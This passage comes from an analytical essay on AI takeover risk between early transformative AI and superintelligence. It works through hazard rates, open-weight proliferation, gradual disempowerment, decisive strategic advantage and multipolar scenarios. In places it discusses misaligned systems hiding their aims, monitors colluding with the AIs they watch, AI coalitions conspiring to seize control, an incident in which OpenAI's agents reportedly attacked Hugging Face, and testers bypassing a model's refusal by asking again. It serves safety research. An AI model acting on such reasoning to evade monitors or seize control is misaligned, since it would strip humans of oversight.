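| 10 years | 10.0 | 9.7 | 2.6 | 22.3 |

About twelve faults are found in the first year, but only about a third of one in the tenth. If all faults are equally dangerous, extending the interval from five years to ten lowers the risk much less than extending it from zero to five.

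But the hard faults might be the ones that matter, since a system that hides its aims is both harder to detect and more likely to attempt a takeover. In the example, researchers find hard faults at a slow, nearly steady rate, and after ten years they have found only about a quarter of them. If these faults are the ones that matter, a better detection method would help far more than another decade with the old one. If AI researchers raised the yearly chance of finding a hard fault from 3% to 30%, one year would uncover about as many as ten years would otherwise.

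*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes what people might do with different amounts of time. A company with a lead of two to nine months over its rivals could rush to hand further work over to AI systems, perhaps by makeshift methods. A lead of one to three years, secured by the US government, would allow a focused safety effort. Ten years, with strong international cooperation, would allow extensive safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff. Going from months to a few years may therefore make the biggest difference to technical research, while institutions might need longer. A half-finished verification system gives little protection, so the year it starts working could add more protection than all the years before it.

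### Time with near-human systems and time without them

Before early transformative AI arrives, researchers have to guess what expert-level systems will be like, and people must do much more of the research themselves than they would afterwards. Kokotajlo thinks even a decade would probably be too short if only humans worked on alignment. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned, human-level AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could solve the problem in a few years.

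That workforce would supply 100 billion researcher-years each calendar year, though experiments and human decisions would limit how many it could use well. Even if only a tiny fraction were useful, three years between expert-level AI and superintelligence would do more for technical safety than a three-year delay before expert-level AI. The estimate depends heavily on the AI systems being aligned. People would first have to find out whether they could trust these systems, which would take up part of the interval.

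Some work is still worth starting before the interval begins. Legislators can write audit rules and engineers can test verification devices without help from expert-level AI, and both jobs depend on slow human processes. The case for starting early is weaker for research that AI will soon do much better. Carlsmith mentions the danger of starting some projects too early, when slightly better AI would let people do them far more efficiently.

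### Whether a calm first stage breeds false confidence

If the interval passes without serious problems, people could come to believe that AI is safe when it isn't. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that handing research to near-human AI might go well at first and make people complacent, leaving little margin for error if something suddenly fails.

The more likely a misaligned system would have been to reveal itself, the more a quiet period should reassure people. Suppose the systems have a 50% chance of being misaligned, and aligned systems cause no trouble. If misaligned systems had a 60% chance of causing visible trouble during the interval, a quiet interval lowers the probability of misalignment to 29%. If they hide well and had only a 10% chance, the probability of misalignment falls only to 47%. People who mistook the second case for the first might drop precautions they still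 needed.

Successful safety work can add to the confusion by removing the visible faults first. In the example of the thirty faults, researchers would find only about one new fault every three years by the end of the decade. This would look like success, even though seven or eight faults would remain, almost all of them hard to find. A longer interval could then make superintelligence more dangerous if people relaxed faster than the systems improved.

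This is a serious objection to trusting a quiet record, but a weaker one to having more time, because four quiet months would provide even less evidence of safety than ten quiet years. A longer interval also gives people time to measure how much they miss. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having AI systems hide errors in a body of research, then testing whether reviewers with AI help can find them. If the reviewers find only 60 of 100 planted errors, a clean report from them isn't proof of safety. The test may still overestimate how well reviewers catch errors unlike the planted ones, including any that a misaligned system hides on its own initiative.

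### Whether safety work speeds up capabilities

Much alignment research also makes AI more useful, which can shorten the interval. For example, stopping a model from cheating on programming tasks makes it a better programmer. Carlsmith responds that companies already spend enormous sums on making AI more capable, so people motivated by safety probably add little by comparison. He also argues that these people can focus on using AI for safety once it exists, without making it arrive sooner.

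Safety research could be worthwhile even if it slightly accelerates AI progress. If it made progress 5% faster, a five-year interval would shrink by about three months. The research would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger by more than three extra months of preparation would have. If preparation has diminishing returns, the last three months of a five-year interval are probably among the least valuable.

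Carlsmith's point about small contributions becomes weaker as the safety effort grows. If a company devotes half its AI labour to alignment, the resulting discoveries could speed up capabilities considerably. This would be especially harmful if alignment research removed whatever was keeping the interval long. For example, if progress was slow mainly because AIs cut corners on long research projects, fixing that problem might shorten the interval from five years to two. Testing reviewers with planted errors carries less of this risk, because it helps people judge how far to trust AI research without making the AIs any more capable.

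## How a longer interval can add risk through exposure and proliferation

While people spend years preparing for superintelligence, expert-level AI systems are already at work, and some of them may be misaligned. More people may also gain access to such systems, including people who are less careful with them. The added risk depends on the hazard rate and, over a long interval, even more on whether that rate rises or falls.

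### From a hazard rate to a total

Let *h*(*t*) be the hazard rate at time *t*. In a very short stretch of time d*t*, the probability of catastrophe is *h*(*t*) d*t*, so the probability of getting through safely is 1 − *h*(*t*) d*t*. Multiplying these probabilities for every stretch up to time *T* gives e^(−*H*), where *H* is the area under the graph of *h* from 0 to *T*. Therefore:

probability of catastrophe within *T* years = 1 − e^(−*H*)

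At a constant 2% a year, *H* after five years is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, and the probability is about 9.5%. (Counting 2% as the risk for each whole year, as in the earlier examples, gives 9.6%.)

If the rate starts at *h*₀ and grows continuously at *g* a year, then *H* = *h*₀ × (e^(*gT*) − 1)/*g*. With a starting rate of 2% and growth of 35% a year, *H* after five years is 0.27 and the probability is about 24%. By then the rate has reached 11.5% a year. The risk in the fifth year alone is about 9%, nearly as much as over all five years at a constant 2% rate.

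| Length of the interval | Rate stays at 2% a year | Rate grows at 35% a year | Rate falls at 35% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| One year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Five years | 9.5% | 24% | 4.6% |
| Ten years | 18% | 84% | 5.4% |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the hazard rate of a world with expert-level AI. Whether the rate rises or falls makes little difference over four months, but over ten years it matters more than any other input. A rate that starts at 1% and grows at 35% a year gives a 60% chance of catastrophe within ten years, while one that starts at 4% and falls at 35% a year gives about 10%. If the rate starts at 2% and falls that fast, the total chance of catastrophe never exceeds 5.6%, however long the interval lasts.

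### Why the rate might grow

The hazard rate could rise partly because more copies of a system are running. If every copy had the same small, independent chance of starting a takeover, the hazard rate would grow in proportion to the number of copies. That number is likely to rise quickly as companies add chips and better software lets each chip run more copies. Strict proportionality is probably too pessimistic, because the millionth copy doing the same office work is unlikely to behave in a new way. But even a weak link between copies and danger could make the hazard rate grow continuously at 35% a year, since that is a rise of only 42% over twelve months.

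People also come to depend more on AI over a longer interval. An electricity company that finds its AI behaving oddly in the first year can switch it off and give the work back to its engineers. By the eighth year the engineers have left, and switching it off means a blackout. Managers will then hesitate, which gives a misaligned system longer to act, so the danger grows even if the system itself hasn't changed.

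The other two reasons are that more people may hold capable systems and that training one gets cheaper.

### How quickly an ability spreads

Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters, or weights, of an *open-weight* model. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped all use of the research model mainly responsible. Nobody could have done this if people had already downloaded the model.

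The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Kimi K2.6, for example, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, had passed that level five months earlier, and GPT-5.5 had reached 158 by April.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. A long attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model. The lag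 had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The lag in 2026 therefore seems to be roughly four to eight months, with the longer end more likely for abilities that developers can't easily practise on public tests.

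If downloadable models stayed six months behind the best ones, a four-month interval would end before anyone could download an expert-level system, while in a ten-year interval anyone could have one for nine and a half years. Such a system might soon run without a data centre. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best AI from a year or less before.

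The lag might not hold. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Companies could also stop publishing the weights of their best models, or governments could forbid them to. Anyone new who wanted such a model would then have to steal one or train their own.

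### The falling cost of training

As algorithms improve, reaching the same level of ability takes less computation. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from about 1.5 times for small training runs to 10 times, and several estimates for language models are close to 3 times.

Suppose the first expert-level system costs $1 billion to train. The table shows what it would cost later to reach the same ability on the same kind of chips, at two of these rates.

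| Time after the first run | Efficiency grows 1.5 times a year | Efficiency grows 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $667 million | $333 million |
| Three years | $296 million | $37 million |
| Ten years | $17 million | $17,000 |

After one year, only large companies and governments could afford the run at either rate. After ten years, many medium-sized companies could afford it at the slower rate, and a hobbyist could at the faster rate. Cheaper chips would lower these costs further.

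The slower rate may fit the later years better, because a training run that gets cheaper also gets smaller, and Gundlach and colleagues found that small runs have benefited less from new algorithms. How fast costs fall also depends on why the interval is long. If superintelligence is ten years away because software has stopped improving, training costs will fall slowly too. If the leading companies have agreed to wait while researchers elsewhere keep publishing better algorithms, costs could fall much faster than the frontier advances.

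### Why the least careful developer matters

Proliferation matters for misalignment because humanity can lose control through any one sufficiently capable system, whoever built it. Even if nine companies align their systems well, a tenth could train one badly and cause that loss of control. This risk is in addition to the usual worry about misuse, such as a criminal using AI to attack a hospital.

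Suppose ten developers each have a system that could cause a takeover. Nine are careful, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of causing one. The tenth is careless and has a 5% chance. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one takeover is about 5.9% a year. Halving the risk at all nine careful developers lowers it only to 5.4%, while halving the risk at the careless one lowers it to 3.4%. A longer interval gives more developers time to build such systems, and the later ones may have less money, less experience and fewer safety staff.

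A new holder can also make a well-aligned system misaligned without meaning to. For example, someone who downloads it could train it further to make as much money as possible, without checking what else it learns from the training.

Some evidence suggests that some developers are more careful than others. AISI found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, helped with attacks without resistance in a joint test by AISI and CAISI. These tests concern misuse, so they are only indirect evidence about misalignment. A model that does whatever anyone asks might have no hidden aims, but a developer that skips precautions against misuse may well skip others.

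The least careful developer determines the level of risk only if its system is capable enough to take over. A copy of last year's best model would have to overcome defenders using this year's best model. Late in a long interval, a hobbyist's $17,000 system might match the first expert-level AI and still have little chance of taking over, if banks, governments and cloud companies had already secured their computers against much more capable AI systems.

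### Systems that fail together

Adding up developers' risks as if they were independent can also overstate the danger. Developers train on much of the same text and copy one another's published methods, and some train on a rival model's outputs. Twenty nearly identical systems may all have a given fault or all lack it.

Suppose each of twenty developers has a 1% chance a year of causing a takeover. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one developer causes a takeover is 18% a year. If all twenty systems share every fault, so that either all of them fail or none does, the chance is 1%. If half of each developer's risk comes from a common fault and half from its own mistakes, the chance is about 10%.

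Shared faults are worse in another way, because the systems that people would use to respond may have them too. A company whose AI misbehaves can use another company's AI to respond if their faults are independent, but if both systems have the same fault, the second may misbehave at the same time, and so may the AI that monitors them both. Twenty similar systems might also cooperate with each other more easily than twenty different ones. Similarity therefore makes it less likely that at least one system fails, but makes a failure harder to contain. Counting holders is also a poor way to estimate the hazard rate when their systems are similar. Twenty groups running unmodified copies of one model add fewer new faults than three groups that each train their own, although each of the twenty can still remove the model's safeguards.

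### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could lose control without a sudden jump in AI ability or a plot by AI systems. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people to function. For example, labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

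AI could weaken each of these ties. Companies that insist on close human supervision lose business to companies that don't. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, so they have less influence over what the economy produces. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits and, like some governments funded by oil, have less reason to listen to citizens. Automated police and armies make protest less effective. Repairing one tie can strain another. For example, if the state replaces lost wages with a regular payment, citizens come to rely for their income on a government that no longer needs their support.

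Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave people permanently unable to influence their own future, and perhaps unable to secure food and land. That would count as takeover as defined here if AI systems ended up with control that people could not take back, even though no AI had set out to seize it.

This route takes time because companies have to replace staff and legislatures have to rewrite tax and welfare laws. A four-month interval would end before most of that had happened, though *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* adds that "gradual" may still mean only a few years. The hazard would therefore start near zero and rise later. If it were zero for four years and 3% a year afterwards, it would add no risk over a four-year interval but about 16% over a ten-year one.

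The main objection, from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or leave power in the hands of a few people. Even if nobody earns wages, some people will own the companies and chips, and aligned AI could invest on their behalf. Governments could tax any income that AI systems kept for themselves. It is hard to see why a few dozen political and business leaders, each with a truthful AI adviser, would compete until all of them had lost control. The essay estimates that everyone losing power despite alignment being solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

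This is a strong objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a danger separate from misalignment. It matters less for the hazard rate, which already includes misaligned AI. The essay accepts that mild misalignment might be enough to cause gradual disempowerment. AI systems that flatter their users and play down distant problems, without seeking power, could make people less willing to resist each step. The essay doubts that such misalignment would last, because millions of superintelligent systems would be working on alignment in the meantime. That argument is weaker for the interval, when superintelligent systems do not yet exist.

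The essay also says that a slow danger gives people time to understand it and respond. Jedlička (2026) makes a related criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that scenarios of this kind include the feedback that makes things worse but omit the feedback that would slow them down, such as organised opposition. The local protests that stopped data-centre projects in early 2026 are a small example. But opposition won't necessarily lower the total risk, since Jedlička also expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause serious social conflict. A government in such a conflict might supervise AI less well, or hand more power to it to win.

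More time to respond doesn't guarantee a response either. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay written in a personal capacity and not for OpenAI or Harvard, contrasts the quick response to COVID-19 with the slow response to climate change. Gradual disempowerment looks more like climate change, because each step benefits somebody and no single step is an emergency.

### Reasons the rate might fall

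The same essay gives a reason to doubt that the hazard rate would stay constant. Because AI systems will help build their successors, misalignment should either shrink or grow from one generation to the next, and staying level would take an unlikely balance. The essay expresses optimism that good engineering can make misalignment shrink, but says that this remains to be seen. The argument therefore makes the constant rate, the middle case in the first table, the least likely of the three, but it doesn't show which of the other two to expect.

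Better safeguards would reduce the rate directly. Adding AI monitors to check the same work helps a great deal if they miss different things. Three monitors that each independently miss 30% of dangerous actions would together miss only 2.7%. According to the essay, this can work today because current models fail by misreading or over-pursuing their assigned task, not by pursuing a hidden aim of their own. If monitors began to cooperate with the systems they watch, the share of dangerous actions missed would rise towards 100%.

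AI can also make targets harder to attack. Security flaws persist partly because programmers' time is expensive and companies prefer to spend it on new features. If AI makes programming nearly free, companies could do both, and a small hospital could afford AI staff to monitor its network around the clock. The essay concludes that AI will probably help defenders more than attackers in computer security, though attackers may adopt it sooner. In that case, the hazard rate could rise for a few years before falling. If it started at 2%, grew at 35% a year for three years and then fell at the same pace, the cumulative risk would be about 10% over the first three years and 23% over ten.

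Early evidence from 2026 suggests that AI helps both defenders and attackers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports signs that AI is finding software flaws at scale, with a spike in disclosures after the release of Claude Mythos. But attackers can use a published repair to learn where the flaw was. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could create working attacks from public Firefox repairs that had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 each. Defenders gain only if they install repairs faster than attackers can study them.

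Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The company's chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. Hospitals could narrow that gap by letting AI install repairs without waiting for people, but this would increase their dependence on AI, which also raises the hazard.

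Limits on chips and model weights could slow the growth in the number of groups that hold dangerous systems. If developers keep the weights of expert-level systems secret and secure, and governments control access to large data centres, a careless group can neither copy a dangerous system nor train one. A cap on the size of training runs would have to tighten as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency grows threefold a year, the cap must fall by a factor of 27 over three years to keep the same ability out of reach, and if it grows 1.5 times a year, the cap must fall by a factor of about 3.4. A lower cap covers more data centres and is harder to enforce, and a secret project could evade it altogether. Limits also can't recall weights already published, so they would be most useful early in the interval, before an expert-level system becomes public.

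### Evidence on which way the rate is moving

People would learn very little from a few years without a catastrophe about whether the risk was rising or falling. Three such years would occur 94% of the time if the annual rate stayed at 2%, 90% of the time if it grew as in the table, and 96% of the time if it fell. To tell the difference, people would have to look at smaller incidents and their causes.

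The hazard rate can be treated as the product of the number of AI copies at work, the rate of serious incidents per copy, and the share of those incidents that people fail to contain. If the number of copies triples in a year while incidents per copy fall by half, the hazard rises by half, provided people contain the same share. A company could therefore truthfully report that its systems were becoming safer while the total danger grew. Raw incident counts can overstate the growth in danger, because better monitoring finds more incidents. Regular tests with planted incidents would help show how much of an increase comes from better monitoring.

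Direct measures of proliferation would help as well, although it is still unclear whether open-weight models are catching up with the frontier. AISI saw their lag in hacking ability narrow between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch AI put their general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. A widening lag on private tests would suggest that fewer actors hold frontier systems. A rise in the lowest observed price of training an expert-level system would suggest the same, but this would require chip scarcity to raise training costs faster than better algorithms lowered them. Researchers could study whether different holders' systems would fail together by taking a fault found in one developer's model and testing for it in all the others.

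For computer security, the most useful comparison is between how long defenders take to install a patch and how long attackers take to work out an attack from it. If most users installed patches within a day and attackers needed a week, AI-assisted defence would be working. For gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the fraction of major business decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. High values wouldn't by themselves prove a loss of control, since people might be delegating to AI that serves them well. A better test would be for people to take over AI's decisions occasionally, for instance by running a power grid or a tax office without AI for a week, and see whether this gets harder each year.

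## Whether one project or many reach superintelligence

A long interval lets more people and organizations get expert-level AI, but not all of them will go on to build superintelligence. The number of projects that do depends mainly on how the front project's lead compares with the interval. If the lead is longer, the front project reaches superintelligence before its nearest rival reaches even early transformative AI. If the interval is many times longer than the lead, several projects go through it at the same time.

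### The lead as a share of the interval

Suppose the leading project is four months ahead of its rival, about as far as open-weight models have trailed closed ones in 2026. If the interval between early transformative AI and superintelligence lasts three months, the leading project reaches superintelligence a month before its rival reaches early transformative AI. If the interval lasts ten years, the rival is about 97% of the way through it when the leading project reaches superintelligence.

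A four-month lead also represents more AI progress when research is faster. At the recent pace, effective compute grows to a little more than twice its starting level in four months. If research runs ten times as fast, it grows about 2,000-fold, which would take more than three years at the recent pace. The rival still reaches each level of ability four months after the leading project, but by then the leading project is much further ahead.

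In the earlier example of software that doubles in efficiency, suppose superintelligence requires twenty doublings, the first doubling takes a month, and two projects follow the same path four months apart. The table shows where the second project is when the first reaches superintelligence, depending on whether each doubling takes less time than the last, the same time, or more.

| Progress | Interval | Lead as a share of the interval | Doublings the rival has completed | Front project's advantage in efficiency |
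|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up | 7.2 months | 55% | about 4 | about 69,000 times |
| Steady | 20 months | 20% | 16 | 16 times |
| Slows down | 8.4 years | 4% | between 19 and 20 | about 1.2 times |

### What widens and narrows a lead

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo compares two such projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they speed up, even though the second car stays three seconds behind. He then adds a strong wind, representing published research, that pushes both cars equally. If most of the acceleration comes from the wind, the distance grows only slightly and the lead in seconds shrinks.

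Suppose a project has 120 secret ideas and its rival discovers ten ideas a month, so the project is a year ahead. If public discoveries then let everyone work ten times as fast, the rival would need only 1.2 months to find 120 ideas. The project would need 1,200 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

Theft also narrows a lead. If a rival can always steal whatever the front project had six weeks ago and use it immediately, the lead can't exceed six weeks. But leaks through spies, defectors and careless employees may not speed up when AI research does. If a spy takes six months to get plans out, the plans are six months out of date at the normal pace of research. If research runs ten times as fast, they are behind by what would be five years of progress at the normal pace. Stolen plans are therefore worth less in a fast takeoff, unless AI also speeds up theft.

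Commercial pressure can either narrow or widen a leading company's lead. A company that keeps its discoveries to itself gives up revenue that could pay for more research. But a known leader attracts talent and investment, gets more data from its users, and can lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a level of technological and other advantages that would let one actor completely dominate the world, according to KatjaGrace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He asks whether a project with such an advantage would use it to form a *singleton*, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve every major global coordination problem. A singleton could be a misaligned AI, a government or a well-aligned AI that mostly leaves people alone.

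Bostrom notes that leading projects in past technological races were typically a few months to a few years ahead. If takeoff took less time than that, the leader would reach superintelligence before any other project began its takeoff. Even if a second project began its takeoff before the first had finished, it could be far weaker when the first reached superintelligence, because most of the gain comes late in an accelerating takeoff. Bostrom also thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage. A participant in the reading group gives the example of a gamble with a 50% chance of world dominance and a 50% chance of destruction. The United States would probably have refused that gamble when it alone had nuclear weapons, but an AI that wasn't averse to risk might accept it.

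Paul Christiano replies in the same instalment that new technology normally spreads, and that a small group with a better method still does less research than everyone else combined. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He considers this conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a company spending $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain.

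An AI may also be able to take over without outproducing the world. Kokotajlo points out in the discussion that a few hundred Spaniards conquered two American empires with help from local rebels. An AI could likewise back one side in a human war and end up in charge.

A very capable AI could also spread without giving its developer any such advantage. KatjaGrace observes that a company might sell versions of its AI to many organisations, each with its own aims. The AI would then do a large share of the world's work, but no single actor would control all the copies.

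### Whether a slow takeoff can still produce a decisive advantage

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's view that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough at the faster pace.

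A common objection is that no project can innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that it doesn't have to, because the leading project can use everyone's published discoveries as well as its own secrets. He thought a company could fund itself from investors for about five years while keeping most of its discoveries private. The Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States, even though it had spies inside the Manhattan Project. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more, even in this kind of takeoff.

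In his scenario, the lead shrinks from a year to six months. By his thirty-year standard, a six-month lead would be decisive only if progress were at least sixty times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo identifies a more basic mistake. He had overlooked that a project's lead in years shrinks when progress speeds up for everyone, even if the project keeps all its secrets.

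A commenter asks whether the number of secret ideas makes an advantage decisive, regardless of the lead in years. If so, the mistake matters much less, because the project with 120 secrets still has them when everyone speeds up. Kokotajlo answers "maybe" and says he would like to see historical data. He still thinks one company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. The company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could take control of one from within, and misaligned AI might already control the company.

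Others disagree about how much military power a lead would bring. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, even against nuclear deterrents. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says this depends on takeoff speed, because a six-month lead in AI is probably decisive if it becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology.

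*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would bring military dominance. If military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, better designs won't help much until factories have built them. A lead big enough to defeat nuclear deterrence may also be hard to get. According to *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), there may be no fixed level of ability at which an AI becomes dominant, and AI systems slightly below superintelligence might be able to resist the first superintelligent one.

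These objections are strongest when the interval is long, because rivals are then close behind and have time to build weapons and defences. But a lead can also grow slowly through the economy. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies under thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some simulations, technology spreads and the follower catches up. In others, the leader uses AI more widely and gains data that improves it, or spends its profits on more hardware, and a modest lead becomes overwhelming without an intelligence explosion.

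A follower in this model does much better if it responds while the gap is still small. A long interval gives it time to respond but doesn't guarantee that it will. Sytsma assumes that AI systems can be deployed reliably and leaves out loss of control, so the model is evidence about who might hold power, not about whether their AI would be aligned.

### Software, chips and factories

The cause of a takeoff affects who can keep up with it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes explosions that need only better software from those that also need better chips or more chip factories.

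| What AI must improve | Longest built-in delay | Who controls the explosion | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months, to train a model | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States | Potentially very high |
| Software and chip technology | Many months, to produce a new stock of chips | The same owners, with influence for suppliers in countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands | Lower |
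| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years, to build factories | These groups and much of the industrial base, probably including China and the Gulf states | Lowest |

Their reasoning fits the comparison between a project's lead and the time from early transformative AI to superintelligence. A company that is four months ahead can complete a training run before its rival catches up, but it can't build a chip factory in that time. A software explosion also runs on chips the company already has, so a foreign supplier that disapproves can do little to slow it by withholding more. If progress needs years of new chips, that supplier can bargain with the company, and governments have time to support domestic competitors.

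The same company might be in both positions in turn. Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario in which software improves about a thousandfold very quickly and then slows down. The leading project would be far ahead for a few months. A rival on the same path four months behind would reach the same plateau four months later, and both would then face a long wait for chips. Power would stay concentrated only if the leading project had used its brief advantage to hold its rivals back.

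They also expect software-driven gains to come first, because AI can automate software research before it can automate factories. So even if power spreads in the later years of the interval, one company or its AI might already have taken control.

### One point of failure or several

If one project reaches superintelligence far ahead of the others, its alignment methods have to work, because nobody else has a comparably capable AI that could notice a problem or stop a takeover. But this project can slow down without losing its lead, and regulators have only one developer to watch.

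With several projects, there are more chances for one to fail, and each has a reason to hurry. But the other projects may notice a misaligned system or defend against it. Suppose each of three projects has an independent 10% chance of producing a superintelligence that attempts a takeover. The chance that at least one does is about 27%. A single project with a 10% risk would therefore be safer, unless rivals in the three-project case could prevent a takeover in about 63% of the cases where one is attempted. If competition raised each of the three projects' risk to 20%, rivals would have to prevent a takeover in about 80% of those cases.

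In *The Polarity Problem*, philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that humanity would probably be safer with many superintelligences than with one. They imagine that only 10% of new AI systems are aligned. A single superintelligence would then have a 10% chance of being aligned, while about 10% of a large population would be aligned and could act as humanity's advocates. People might also have some influence as members of a coalition, as small countries do.

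The example offers limited reassurance because the aligned systems would be outnumbered nine to one. It also assumes that alignment succeeds or fails independently in each system, but systems built by similar methods may share faults. If 90% of systems were aligned, a single superintelligence would have a 90% chance of being safe, while a large population would almost certainly include some misaligned systems. Having many systems would then be safer only if the aligned majority could prevent the misaligned minority from doing irreversible damage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could also become casualties of a long conflict between AI systems, even if many of those systems were aligned.

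### Attack, defence and lag

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model whether a second AI would be ready in time. Let *A* be the time the first AI needs to plan and carry out an attack, *D* the time the second needs to prepare a defence, and *L* the lag between them. The first AI wins if:

*A* < *L* + *D*

If a defence takes three days, the first AI wins easily when the lag is 60 days and an attack takes six. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, the second AI's defence is ready on day 18, before the attack is complete, and both AIs survive.

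They think attacks may well be quicker than defences, partly because of how computer security works. Suppose a network has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find one at random. The chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker will use is only 1%, but it rises to 99% if the defender finds 99 flaws. The advantage therefore shifts from the attacker to the defender as the effort put into finding flaws becomes very large.

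The length of takeoff drops out of this model, which seems to conflict with the idea that the ratio of lead to interval matters. It drops out because the model assumes that both AIs take equally long to become able to fight, and that the second AI is helpless until it reaches that point. The assumption of helplessness is doubtful in a slow takeoff. A rival four months into a ten-year interval has nearly the same abilities as one eight months in, so it could start preparing a defence before it could attack anyone. The length of the interval therefore affects *A* and *D*, even though it doesn't appear in the inequality.

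### Whether AI systems would check one another

Rivals provide protection only if their AI systems oppose a misaligned one instead of joining it. In a 2007 talk transcribed in the discussion under *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro proposed a large society of AI systems and humans under a common constitution. Humans would probably think too slowly to monitor the AI systems, but the systems could monitor each other, and each would have an interest in stopping others from breaking the rules. In the discussion under his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo worries that powerful AI systems could instead form a coalition to overthrow the existing order and put themselves in charge.

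Two misaligned systems with different aims might join forces to take over, though an aligned system would have no reason to join them. If a joint takeover had a 60% chance of success and the two agreed to share control equally, each could expect 30% of what it would get from ruling alone. Humans are unlikely to offer either system that much for exposing the other. But each would have to trust its partner to keep the agreement after the takeover, when nobody could enforce it.

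A longer interval between early transformative AI and superintelligence makes it more plausible that AI systems from different projects will oppose each other, and also that they will conspire. Systems with similar abilities are better at detecting each other's plans, but they are also more useful as partners and less able to break a bargain without a fight. If the leading project is ahead of its rivals by more than this interval, the first superintelligence has no equal to oppose it or conspire with it.

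Much therefore depends on whether at least one capable system is aligned. If three systems each have a 10% chance of being misaligned, the chance that all three are misaligned is 0.1% when those risks are independent and 10% when the systems share every fault.

The Hugging Face incident offers limited evidence for both possibilities. OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack, while Hugging Face defended itself with a model from another developer. But the agents came from one company and had similar tasks, and people directed the defence. The incident doesn't show whether superintelligent systems from rival companies would trust one another.

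### How competition changes the interval

The number of projects can affect the interval's length as well as depend on it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. The model covers the time from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top experts in every field, so it ends before superintelligence.

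Each company decides how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. It accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least:

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

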